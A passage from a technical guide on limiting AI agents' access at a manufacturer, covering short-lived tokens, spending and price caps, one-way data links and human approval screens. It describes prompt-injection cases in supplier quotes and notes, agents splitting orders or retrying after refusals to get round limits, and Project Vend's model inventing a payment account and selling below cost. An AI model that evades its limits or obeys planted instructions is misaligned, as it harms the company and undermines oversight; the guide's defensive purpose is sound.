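| sub | Buyer 17 | The person the agent acts for |
| act | Reorder agent | The program that is acting |
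| aud | ERP system | The only system that should accept the token |
| exp | 10:05:00 | When the token expires |
| jti | 8841-1 | The token's own number |
| authorization_details | Create 1 purchase order: supplier 212, this bearing, at most 200 | What the token permits |
| cnf | Fingerprint of the application's public key | Whose signature must come with each call |

Another draft, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that systems currently record the acting program inconsistently. It proposes fixed meanings for these fields so that they always distinguish the program from the person who authorised it.

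Many of the reorder agent's 40 daily orders start when stock falls below a set level, with no buyer involved. The agent then requests a token in its own name, so the token's "sub" field identifies the agent instead of a person. The company records which stock rule started the task and who owns that rule so that it can trace these orders.

### A stable identity with temporary permissions

A company can keep access short-lived without creating a new identity for every task. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on roles, tokens and approvals. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task.

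Its reason is that somebody has to manage each identity throughout its life, including assigning an owner, replacing its credentials, suspending it and eventually retiring it. With a new identity for each order, the reorder agent would use 14,600 a year. A reviewer who wanted to know what the agent did in March would have to piece together its history from about 1,200 identities. Kasselman and colleagues also require one stable identifier per agent, since access decisions and audit records depend on it.

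Under this arrangement, the agent's baseline is the small set of permissions it keeps between tasks, and an elevation is a temporary grant of permissions beyond that. The reorder agent's baseline could be permission to read stock levels, with an elevation for each purchase order. Microsoft adds that the agent should return to the baseline automatically when the work ends, because temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

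### Agent-specific standards in late 2026

The company can build most of this sequence from standards that predate AI agents. Standards written for agents leave more for the company to work out.

The Model Context Protocol matters most in practice because so many tools use it. Several rules in its July 2026 version support task-scoped access (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). The application must request a token for one named tool server and attach it to every HTTP request. The server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass the agent's token to another system.

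However, authorisation is optional, and these rules cover only tools an application reaches over HTTP. A tool that runs as a local program on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, typically the computer's settings. This does not make the credentials short-lived.

Another rule can broaden access over time. If a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the server's response lists the required scope. The application should request a new token with that scope plus every scope it has requested before. This preserves the permissions the agent needs for other operations, but an agent that runs for months could collect nearly every scope it has ever used. The pump maker's application therefore clears its list of requested scopes when a task ends, and the issuer rejects any scope that isn't on the task's sheet.

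The July release also puts the name of the tool in the header of each request. This lets a gateway, a program that screens traffic between systems, authorise calls without opening the message, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Blocking a tool such as "delete supplier" is therefore easy. An order's quantity and supplier are still inside the message, so a gateway that checks only headers would let an oversized order through.

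The Model Context Protocol's standard sign-in opens a browser for a person to approve access, which doesn't work for a pricing agent that runs at night. An earlier version of the protocol mentioned a sign-in method for programs, but later versions dropped it. In *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, McAdams (2025) proposed bringing it back, and it now exists as an extension. According to Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials*, the agent can prove its identity with a long-lived secret or a short-lived signed statement, and the statement is preferable because a leaked secret works until someone replaces it. A second extension lets a company control access to tool servers through its central sign-in system. The OpenID Foundation (2026) proposed an event to test whether different vendors' products work together using this extension. Both extensions need explicit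 support in the agent's software and are never active by default, according to Model Context Protocol, so a company has to ask its vendor whether they are supported.

The IETF's work is at an earlier stage. By September 2026, its working group on workload identity had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The July text describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. It does not explain how to translate a task into permissions, so even a finished standard might not replace the pump maker's task sheets.

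### How much exposure short access removes

One way to compare standing and temporary access is to multiply the number of suppliers an agent can write to by the number of minutes it can do so. With standing access to 600 suppliers, the reorder agent's exposure each day is

600 suppliers × 1,440 minutes = 864,000 supplier-minutes

With a three-minute token for each of its 40 orders, and one supplier per token, it is

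40 orders × 3 minutes × 1 supplier = 120 supplier-minutes

The agent has write access to one supplier at a time instead of 600, and for a twelfth of the day. Its total write access, measured as suppliers multiplied by time, is therefore 7,200 times less.

Cutting the access time twelvefold doesn't cut the risk of harm twelvefold. The risk from stolen tokens falls a great deal, because a thief would have to use one within three minutes and could affect only one supplier. But the shorter time doesn't reduce the risk from prompt injection, which takes effect during a valid task.

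Limiting each token to one supplier may not help either. A dishonest supplier probably wants the agent to change that supplier's own record, which the token covers, for example by agreeing to a higher price. The token stops this attack only if it permits nothing except creating an order at the price already on file. Supplier-minutes don't measure this protection because they count all write access equally. They also leave out honest mistakes, which happen during valid tasks too.

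The arithmetic is more useful for choosing an expiry time. Cutting the token's life from three minutes to one would remove another 80 supplier-minutes, or less than 0.01% of the original exposure. If the ERP system sometimes takes two minutes to respond, the shorter limit would make some orders fail while barely reducing exposure.

### Agents that never stop

The maintenance agent reads sensors on 200 machines day and night, so its task never ends. If it reads every machine once a minute and needs a new token each time, the issuer will produce 288,000 tokens a day and the agent will still always have access. Standing read access is reasonable here and belongs in the agent's baseline, provided it covers only sensor readings and repair history.

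The issuer can withhold write access until an alarm occurs. For example, if a bearing stays above 90°C for five minutes, the issuer lets the agent open one work order for that machine within the next ten minutes. At about six work orders a day, the agent has about 60 machine-minutes of write access per day, compared with 288,000 if it could always write to all 200 machines.

The alarm now controls access, so the company has to consider who could trigger a false one. The agent must not be able to, because it could then give itself write access at any time. A separate program with a fixed rule should raise the alarm. Someone who can alter the readings or the 90°C threshold could still trigger it. IMPO's *Manufacturing's AI Future Depends on Identity Security* describes a typical way for an intruder to gain access: a contractor setting up a production line gets an account with broad rights and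 a password that never expires, and the account keeps working long after the contractor's last visit.

The pump maker can make forgery harder by having each sensor digitally sign its readings and by requiring two symptoms of trouble, such as heat and vibration. It should also limit the effect of forged alarms by having the issuer stop granting access and alert a foreman after 20 alarms in a day. One false work order is a nuisance, but 200 at once would hide the real ones. Attackers could also hide a real fault by keeping the readings low, so the plant's own safety alarms need to work without the agent.

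Automatic renewal can undo the benefit of short-lived access. If an application renews a three-minute write token every time it expires, it will use 480 tokens a day and always have write access. An intruder in the application would also receive each new token.

Much of the software for agents has token renewal built in. Model Context Protocol's instructions for agents that run without a user tell developers to get a new token before the old one expires, and the protocol's official software does so automatically. OAuth also has refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say an issuer will typically not provide a refresh token when it swaps one temporary credential for another, but can do so for work that continues after the user has left. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become particularly important because agents do so much work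 of this kind.

The identity certificate and the maintenance agent's read access can renew automatically. Before each renewal of write access, the issuer should repeat the policy decision and check that the task or alarm is still open. It should also cap the total write-access time, for example at nine minutes per purchase order. The issuer has to enforce this cap because the application could keep requesting renewals.

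### Delays and outages

The extra steps take time. In Okta's demonstration, 37 seconds passed between the analyst starting in a browser and the agent having a secure connection to the server. That was a single run by a vendor, and it included a sign-in by a person, which most of the reorder agent's tasks don't need. Even at 37 seconds each, 40 orders a day would wait a total of about 25 minutes, and bearings take days to arrive. Delay matters more when something has to happen within a second or two, such as stopping a machine, but the machine's own controls should handle that.

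An outage at the issuer is a more serious objection, because the company now depends on two systems instead of the ERP system alone. An issuer that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the outages fall at random, they will delay about 15 of the year's 14,600 orders. A two-hour outage does no harm when the factory has three days of bearings in stock, but it could halt a production line if the factory uses a part within hours of delivery.

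The company has to decide in advance what happens when the issuer is down.

| Choice | During an outage | Main danger | Use at the pump maker (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The agent gets no new tokens and its work waits | A long outage stops a line | Orders, prices and work orders |
| Fail open | Systems accept expired tokens, or none | An attacker who can crash the issuer gets standing access | None |
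| Emergency account | A named person does urgent work by hand | The account stays in use afterwards | Parts that would run out within hours |

Failing closed is the better default for anything an agent can change. It follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access unless something allows it, and staff will notice quickly when orders stop. Failing open keeps production running, but it gives attackers a reason to cause outages.

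The emergency account covers the few cases that can't wait. The pump maker keeps the account's password in a safe. If the issuer fails when the factory has five hours of seals left, the head of purchasing takes out the password and places one order. An alert goes to the security team, and IT changes the password the same day. The agent never gets access to this account. The account must also work without the issuer, or both will fail at the same time.

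A longer-lived token removes most of the problem for the maintenance agent's read access. If a token lasts four hours and the application renews it every hour, the agent always has at least three hours left when an outage begins. This works only if the sensor database can check the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. Some systems instead query the issuer on every call to confirm that the token is still valid. The company can then cut off a stolen token at once, but an outage will stop every call, even those with unexpired tokens.

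### Old systems and maintenance windows

The pump maker's production scheduling system is 20 years old and accepts only one shared password. Factories have a lot of equipment like this. In a survey by the security company Netwrix, 24% of manufacturers had just-in-time access for privileged accounts, compared with 30% of organisations overall. A Netwrix researcher reports these figures in IMPO and notes that the accounts on production systems and machine controllers were never designed for modern access management.

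The usual solution is to put a gateway in front of the old system. The gateway holds the shared password, accepts short-lived tokens from the agent, and makes only the calls that each token permits. Kasselman and colleagues similarly allow for an agent to exchange its modern credential for one that an older system accepts. Project Navi (2026), a small company that answered NIST's request for comments, proposes the same kind of separation for coding agents: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that does the work.

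A gateway is only a partial fix because the password still never expires. Anyone who learns it can bypass the gateway unless the network blocks every other route to the old system. The old system's log will also show the gateway's name for every call, so the gateway has to keep its own record of the agent and task behind each one. And since the gateway can do everything the password allows, it could become a confused deputy. It must decide whether to allow each call based on the agent's token, never on its own access to the old system.

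Changing the shared password may require a restart that stops production. IMPO's article advises manufacturers to schedule such changes through the same process as mechanical work. If the pump maker stops the line one Sunday each quarter, a password that leaks the next day could stay valid for three months. The company would have to either make an unplanned stop or rely on the network block until the next planned one.

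The plant can still use the planned Sunday stop if it installs the gateway beforehand. In the weeks before the stop, it moves its programs to the gateway and watches the network for anything that still connects directly. During the stop, IT changes the password and enters the new one only in the gateway. Everyone who learned the old password over 20 years then loses access at once, as does any forgotten program that still uses it. The engineers run each production job once before they leave on Sunday, to find any such program before the line starts on Monday morning.

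## Limits on machines, payments, prices and customer data

A short-lived token for one task still lets an agent do that task badly, and it can't limit the combined effect of many tasks. Suppose a fault in the pump maker's stock database makes 40 parts look sold out overnight. Each apparent shortage starts a genuine task, so the credential issuer grants 40 valid, narrow tokens. With no limit on total purchases, the reorder agent buys 40 lots of parts that the factory already has.

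The company can set how large an action may be, how often it may happen, who may receive the money, and how long people have to undo it. The table shows illustrative limits for purchase orders, with amounts in euros.

| Limit | Setting for purchase orders (illustrative) | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most €5,000 per order | One enormous order |
| Rate | At most 40 orders and €60,000 in any 24 hours | Many ordinary-looking orders |
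| Recipient | Approved suppliers only, at most €10,000 each in any 24 hours | Money going to a stranger or to one favoured supplier |
| Reversibility | The ERP system holds each order for 30 minutes before sending it | Mistakes that a buyer spots quickly |

The ERP system has to enforce these limits because it receives every order, and an instruction in the agent's prompt wouldn't block anything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend constraints that agents cannot override, including policies built into the interfaces that agents call. They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company can use that classification to see where it needs the tightest limits.

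Limits inside each token aren't enough either, since a token covers only its own order, so the ERP system has to keep a running total across all orders. It should add each order to the total before accepting it. Otherwise, two orders that arrive at the same moment could both pass when there was room for only one.

An agent can get round a limit on single orders by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. If it needs a €12,000 motor assembly, it could place three €4,000 orders for the parts. This can happen without an attacker. Yang and colleagues found that many models try another route when the ordinary one fails. The €10,000 limit on total spending with the supplier would stop the third order.

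### Spending caps

If the company limited only the size and number of orders, the agent could spend 40 × €5,000 = €200,000 a day. Its orders average €1,200 each, or €48,000 a day in total. A daily cap of €60,000 leaves room for busy days and cuts the most the agent could spend in a day by 70%.

The cap limits the loss per day, so the total depends on how long the problem lasts:

maximum spending = €60,000 × days until someone notices

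The loss would be €180,000 over a three-day weekend and €600,000 over ten days. Halving the cap would halve these amounts but would also block ordinary orders. Noticing the problem twice as fast would also halve the loss, without blocking any orders.

A monthly cap can be tighter than the daily one because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Thirty normal days total €1,440,000, so a monthly cap of €1,500,000 is about 4% above normal, compared with 25% for the daily cap. The daily cap alone would allow €1,800,000 over the same thirty days.

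The pump maker applies the cap to spending over the previous 24 hours. If the cap reset at midnight instead, an agent could spend €60,000 at 23:50 and another €60,000 at 00:10.

Separate budgets for each supplier also add up. With 600 suppliers at €10,000 each, the agent could spend €6 million a day without an overall cap. The payments company Dakota requires customers who add a payee to an agent's list to also have a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments, because each new payee would otherwise bring a new budget.

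Caps don't stop thefts small enough to stay under them. A dishonest supplier who overcharges by €600 a day would take €219,000 in a year without triggering a limit. To catch this, somebody has to compare prices and deliveries with what the company expected.

### Reading sensors, opening work orders and changing setpoints

The maintenance agent can read sensors and open work orders, but it has no access to setpoints, the targets that a controller tries to hold, such as the speed of pump 47. Reading a sensor doesn't change the machine. A mistaken work order wastes a technician's time, but a foreman can cancel it. A wrong setpoint can take effect within seconds and ruin the pump before anyone notices.

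The most detailed official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It is voluntary and written for operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it applies equally well to a factory. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners refers readers to it for advice on governing AI in operational technology.

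CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false information. They also write that predictive models, which learn patterns in data such as vibration readings, usually run close to the machines, while language models usually run on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The pump maker similarly runs its fixed alarm rule in the plant and its maintenance agent outside the plant network.

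#### One-way data flows

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out, so the AI system never has a lasting connection into the plant. When data must cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer.

The pump maker does this with a data diode, a device that carries signals in one direction only. One common design uses an optical fibre with a light source on the plant side and only a light detector on the other. Every minute, a server in the plant sends out the latest readings, and a database on the business network stores them. The agent's "read sensor" tool queries that database. Someone who takes over the agent can't send a command to a machine through the diode, whatever credentials they find.

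A one-way link can't carry requests to resend lost readings, so each reading includes a timestamp and a sequence number. Without them, a broken link would look like a machine running steadily. The diode also protects only its own path, so an attacker can try any separate remote connection a contractor has into the plant.

A bad instruction from the agent can also reach a machine through a person. If the agent's work order tells a technician to raise the pressure in a pipe, the technician may do it. The pump maker therefore has the agent choose the machine and the type of job from fixed lists, and the work order labels any further text as the agent's suggestion.

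Even advice that looks correct can be expensive. CISA and its partners give a fictional example of a company that considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. They list the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. They also want false alarms to be rare, because frequent ones tire and distract operators.

#### Gateways and independent safety systems

Some companies will want an agent to adjust machines directly, for instance to save energy. CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI when no person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Direct control also requires a path into the plant network, so the company gives up the protection of a one-way link.

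If the pump maker ever took this step, it would put a gateway on that path. The gateway would accept only commands that set the speed of pump 47 to between 1,350 and 1,600 revolutions per minute, and it would limit the total change in any hour to 25 revolutions per minute. Starting at 1,500, the agent would need six hours to reach the lower limit, which gives the people on shift time to notice. An engineer would confirm each change, and the pump's own controller would check the range again in case the gateway failed.

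The plant also has to keep running without the agent. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a plant stops using the AI system and returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so they need to practice doing so regularly.

Range limits can miss dangerous combinations. Low coolant flow and high cutting speed may each be safe on the lathe, but together they could overheat it. An independent safety system covers this case because it measures the danger directly. On the lathe, a thermal switch with its own sensor cuts the power at a fixed temperature. It needs no network, and neither the agent nor the gateway can change it. Larger plants have safety instrumented systems, which use separate sensors and logic to shut down a process.

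This separation would matter even if the agent were highly reliable. An agent meant to reduce stoppages might raise the shutdown temperature if it could, much as the uptime agent in the Australian agency's example disables security updates.

### Creating suppliers, approving orders and releasing money

The reorder agent's old account could add a supplier, order from it and pay it. Separation of duties means dividing such a process so that nobody can complete it alone. Companies have long done this to prevent fraud by employees, and it works for agents too.

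| Step | Who does it at the pump maker (illustrative) | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier or change its bank details | A finance clerk | The clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Approve an order | The ERP system within the caps; the head of purchasing above them | Part, price and supplier match the company's records |
| Record a delivery | Warehouse staff | Someone counts the goods |
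| Approve an invoice | Matching software, or a clerk if anything differs | Invoice matches the order and the delivery |
| Release the money | The head of finance | Payments go out once a day, after a review |

The reorder agent proposes orders and performs none of these steps. A hidden instruction in a quotation could still make it propose a bad order, but it couldn't also create a fake supplier record or release the money.

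The daily payment run delays the step that is hardest to reverse. The company can cancel an order for bearings and can usually return unwanted ones, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. It therefore also waits three days before paying a new or changed bank account. Railway similarly delays deletions by 48 hours.

Separating duties won't catch a bad price that is in the order itself. If the agent orders bearings at twice the usual price, the invoice and the delivery will both match the order. The reorder agent may therefore order only at the price already on the supplier's record.

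The Australian agency and its partners recommend separate agents with separate roles. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so a second agent's approval can add less protection than it seems to.

### Card rules and limited payment credentials

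The main rules on card data come from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC). They cover card payments in the pump maker's online shop, but not its bank transfers to suppliers. The rules are set out in PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1. PCI SSC began work on the next version in June 2026 with a *Request for Comments* that specifically invites ideas that would support AI.

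Since 31 March 2025, the standard has required companies to limit each account used by a program to the privileges the program needs to operate. Companies must also review these accounts periodically. They must review people's accounts at least every six months, but they choose the interval for programs' accounts through their own risk analysis. A program's access may therefore go unreviewed for longer than an employee's, even though an agent's work can change quickly. The pump maker applies the six-month limit to its agents too.

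The standard also suggests simple restrictions on program accounts, such as limiting which computers can use them and at what hours. These would suit the pricing agent, which works only at night from one server. The standard says companies "may wish to consider" just-in-time access to privileged accounts, so a company can comply while leaving standing access in place.

PCI SSC's *AI Principles* apply these ideas to AI. They are guidance, but AI systems must still meet the existing standards. An AI system should have its own limited credentials, which the company can track and revoke. It should not give management-level approval, because it can't accept responsibility, but it may advise on a decision and carry it out once a person has approved it. For software updates, the principles allow that approval to range from blanket permission to a separate decision for each system, depending on the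 risk. The pump maker's order caps are similar to blanket permission, and the head of purchasing is responsible for them.

For payments, the council suggests replacing the real card number with single-use card numbers or payment tokens. A company can limit how much can be spent with them in total, how often they can be used, how long they stay valid and at which merchant they work. The council notes that these limits go beyond its requirements. If the maintenance department needs a €90 gasket from a web shop, a card number that works once, at that shop, for up to €100 is far safer than the company's real card.

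#### Signed payment mandates

A newer approach records what a person has authorised in a form that the seller and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, version 0.2 of a specification for purchases by agents, calls these records mandates. For a purchase without a person present, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits of the purchase. A person reads and signs them on a trusted screen that doesn't use a language model. The signed limits are an "open" mandate, tied to the agent's cryptographic key.
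2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs the exact contents of the order.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that order. It includes a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
4. The merchant checks the order against the signed limits. The company that supplies the payment credential separately checks the payment, then releases a credential for it.
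5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is limited to this order.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows limits on the payees, the range of amounts and the total budget for repeated purchases. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task. All checks must run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the merchant's code rejects an order outside the limits even if the model has followed a hidden instruction.

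The first step is the weak point because a hidden instruction could lead the agent to draft overly generous limits, and the person might sign them without reading closely. The protocol also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule stops the agent from approving several orders under one mandate, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow it. A merchant can't see what an agent has presented to other merchants, while the credential supplier sees more of the payments and is better placed to stop repeated use.

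AP2 would probably help the pump maker most with occasional purchases from web shops. Its regular suppliers send invoices that it pays weeks later, and both sides would have to change their systems to use mandates. The caps in the ERP system need no cooperation from suppliers.

### Price limits

The pricing agent needs permission to change prices, so the company has to limit the changes. An obvious rule is that no price may move by more than 5% a day. But small cuts multiply:

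0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698

After seven daily cuts, the price is 69.8% of the original, and after 30 it is about 21%. The limit gives people time to notice the fall but doesn't stop it.

The shop therefore also needs a fixed minimum price for each product. Suppose a pump sells for €1,000 and its minimum price is €780. Four cuts of 5% lower the price to €814.51. The shop rejects a fifth cut because it would lower the price to €773.78. If the shop sells 50 pumps at €780 before anyone notices, it takes in €11,000 less than at the original price, a figure the company can calculate in advance. The shop also needs a maximum price, because seven increases of 5% would raise the price by 40.7%.

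The shop must compare each new price with the price 24 hours earlier. If it compares each new price only with the one just before it, the agent could make seven 5% cuts in one night.

The finance department should set the minimum price from costs it has checked, say once a quarter, and no agent should be able to edit it. In the earlier example, the reorder agent misread a casting's price as $4.80, and the ERP system lowered the pump's unit cost. If the shop had recalculated the minimum from that cost every night, the minimum would have fallen too. Finance will have to raise the minimum sooner than planned if the price of metal jumps.

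Sometimes the company will want to sell a product below its minimum price, for example to clear old stock. A manager can then set a lower minimum for that product, with an end date. This takes some work, but a person should decide whether to sell below cost.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a model control a real shop's stock and prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of this test. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

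The part of the *Project Vend* prompt quoted by Willison included limits. It warned that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it listed the machine's capacity with an instruction not to place orders "excessively larger than this". A model has to interpret "excessively", whereas a purchasing system could have rejected any order for more than 30 of a product.

The shop lost money. Employees asked for tungsten cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell at a loss. Customers persuaded it to provide discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a cube. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a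 plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

A minimum price at the checkout would have prevented the sales below cost, and a fixed payment account would have prevented the invented one.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could collect payment before ordering, and Anthropic instructed it to research costs and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person had to be involved. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

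Anthropic considers the required procedure one of the most effective changes. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

One of Anthropic's changes shows the weakness of having agents supervise each other. The company added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose financial discipline. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this poor judgment partly to the agent running on the same model as Claudius. A separate agent that made custom merchandise worked better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles.

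Under the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. All four cost the shop money. If a company caps only discounts, an agent that tends to please customers may compensate them in another way, so the cap should cover the total value of everything the agent gives away.

Claudius could also make commitments without a payment tool. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On another occasion, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. For a real company, messages like these could lead to a dispute over whether it had made a binding offer. This is another reason for the reorder agent not to email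 suppliers.

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers, many of whom were trying to trick the agent, and the models date from 2025, so the losses are weak evidence of how well a current model would run a normal shop. The case for a minimum price at the checkout holds either way, because a good pricing agent would rarely set a price that low.

### Customer data

Spending caps don't help with customer data, because the company can't reverse a leak. The best protection is to keep the data from the agent. PCI SSC's standard pairs least privilege with "need to know", which limits access to the least data a job requires. An agent with read-only access may hold few privileges and still see far more data than it needs.

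To set prices, the agent needs the number of pumps sold at each price. It seldom needs the buyers' identities, and it never needs their card numbers. The pump maker therefore gives it a database view, a stored query that shows only selected data.

| In the shop's order record | What the pricing agent receives (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Product, quantity and price | Weekly totals for each product and price |
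| Customer's name and email address | Nothing |
| Delivery address | Sales region |
| Type of customer | Distributor or end user |
| Card number | Nothing |
| Delivery note | Nothing |

The view also removes a route for prompt injection, because weekly totals contain no text from customers. Customers write the delivery notes, and a note could contain a hidden instruction to cut a price.

**Aggregates** such as these totals can still reveal individuals. If only one distributor in a region bought a certain pump last week, the region's total for that pump is that distributor's order. The view should merge any group with fewer than, say, five customers into a larger one. Someone could also subtract one total from another to isolate a customer, so the agent gets a fixed set of totals and can't write its own queries.

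**Masked fields** hide part of a value or replace it. PCI SSC suggests giving AI systems shortened card numbers when they don't need the full ones. If the pricing agent has to measure repeat purchases, the database can replace each customer's name with a code. However, anyone who knows the date and contents of one of a customer's orders can still find the code, and then every other order with the same code.

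**Row-level rules** control which records a query returns. If a sales manager asks an agent to explain the price that customer 3051 paid, the agent needs only that customer's orders. The database adds the condition "customer 3051" to every query, so even a request for all orders returns only that customer's. The customer number must come from the token, because a hidden instruction could make the model supply a different one.

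PCI SSC's standard similarly restricts access to stored card data. Only the responsible administrators may query it directly. Other users have to go through an application or another controlled method that limits what they can do. That rule covers people, while the least-privilege rule covers program accounts. Still, there is little reason to give an agent broader access than an employee.

Limits on reading matter even more because ending an agent's access doesn't erase what it has read. If the pricing agent reads 500 customers' addresses and its token then expires, the addresses remain in the conversation, and the model can still include them in a later message. The pump maker therefore starts a new conversation for each task and deletes the old one.

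Copies of data can survive in an agent's notes or in a trained model. Claudius kept notes because its full history was too long for the model to process, and an agent's notes may outlast the task that produced them. Data is harder to remove from a trained model than from notes. CISA and its partners warn that if a company trains a model on short-lived plant data, the model may retain some of it for much longer.

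Detailed logs can conflict with limits on customer data. PCI SSC advises recording enough of an AI system's inputs and reasoning to explain its output, but a complete log of the inputs would contain every address the agent read. The pump maker can restrict access to the log and delete old entries, though it would then have less evidence for investigating an incident. The pricing agent mostly avoids this problem because its inputs are only sales totals, costs and stock levels.

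## Handling an agent's request for more access

A technician opens pump 47 to replace its bearing and finds that the shaft is worn too, but the maintenance agent's task sheet doesn't allow it to reserve a new shaft. The company can refuse the extra permission, ask a person to decide, approve it under a rule, or give the agent a limited allowance of extra access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

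### Matching the response to the request

| Request (illustrative) | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a shaft and add it to pump 47's work order | Approve by rule: one extra part from that pump's parts list | A foreman can cancel it the same day |
| Read the manuals and drawings of similar pumps | Let the agent draw on a budget | Nobody can list in advance which ones will help, and reading changes nothing |
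| Add a new supplier | Ask a finance clerk | It happens a few times a month, and a false record could lead to a false payment |
| Release a payment | Refuse | The company may never get the money back |

When an agent asks for more access, a person can do the task instead of granting the permission. For example, a clerk can check a new supplier and create the record, so the reorder agent still can't add suppliers. An overdue payment can go to the head of finance in the same way.

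A refusal should include the reason and who can do the work instead, because the agent may otherwise look for another way to do the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. The pump maker's issuer therefore stops the task and alerts a person after three refusals in a row.

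### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published that month, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because most of the prompts were probably harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them, and a user who never reads any might do the same. To tell these users apart, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see who notices it.

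*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users of the real product approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. People do push back when deciding what work to do, though many may simply have wanted a different plan.

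This is good evidence of habit, but it has limits. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automated reviewer that replaced the prompts by default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If the pump maker asked a buyer to approve each of the reorder agent's 40 daily orders, the buyer would pass 50 prompts on the second day. It is better to save approvals for the few requests that fall outside a task sheet.

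### What an approver needs to see

An approver can read a request carefully and still miss the danger if the approval prompt leaves it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the approver can't tell that the file contains rows the user said not to send.

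Hossain and colleagues argue that the approver needs to see the user's original restriction, the exact action, its effect in combination with earlier steps, and evidence for each claim. They tested this on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests using one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
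|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be anything from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half of all requests were harmful. Approvers who see one bad request a year will probably do worse, so the pump maker has a strong reason to refuse payment requests outright.

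For a new supplier, the clerk's screen could look like this.

| On the screen | Example (illustrative) |
|---|---|
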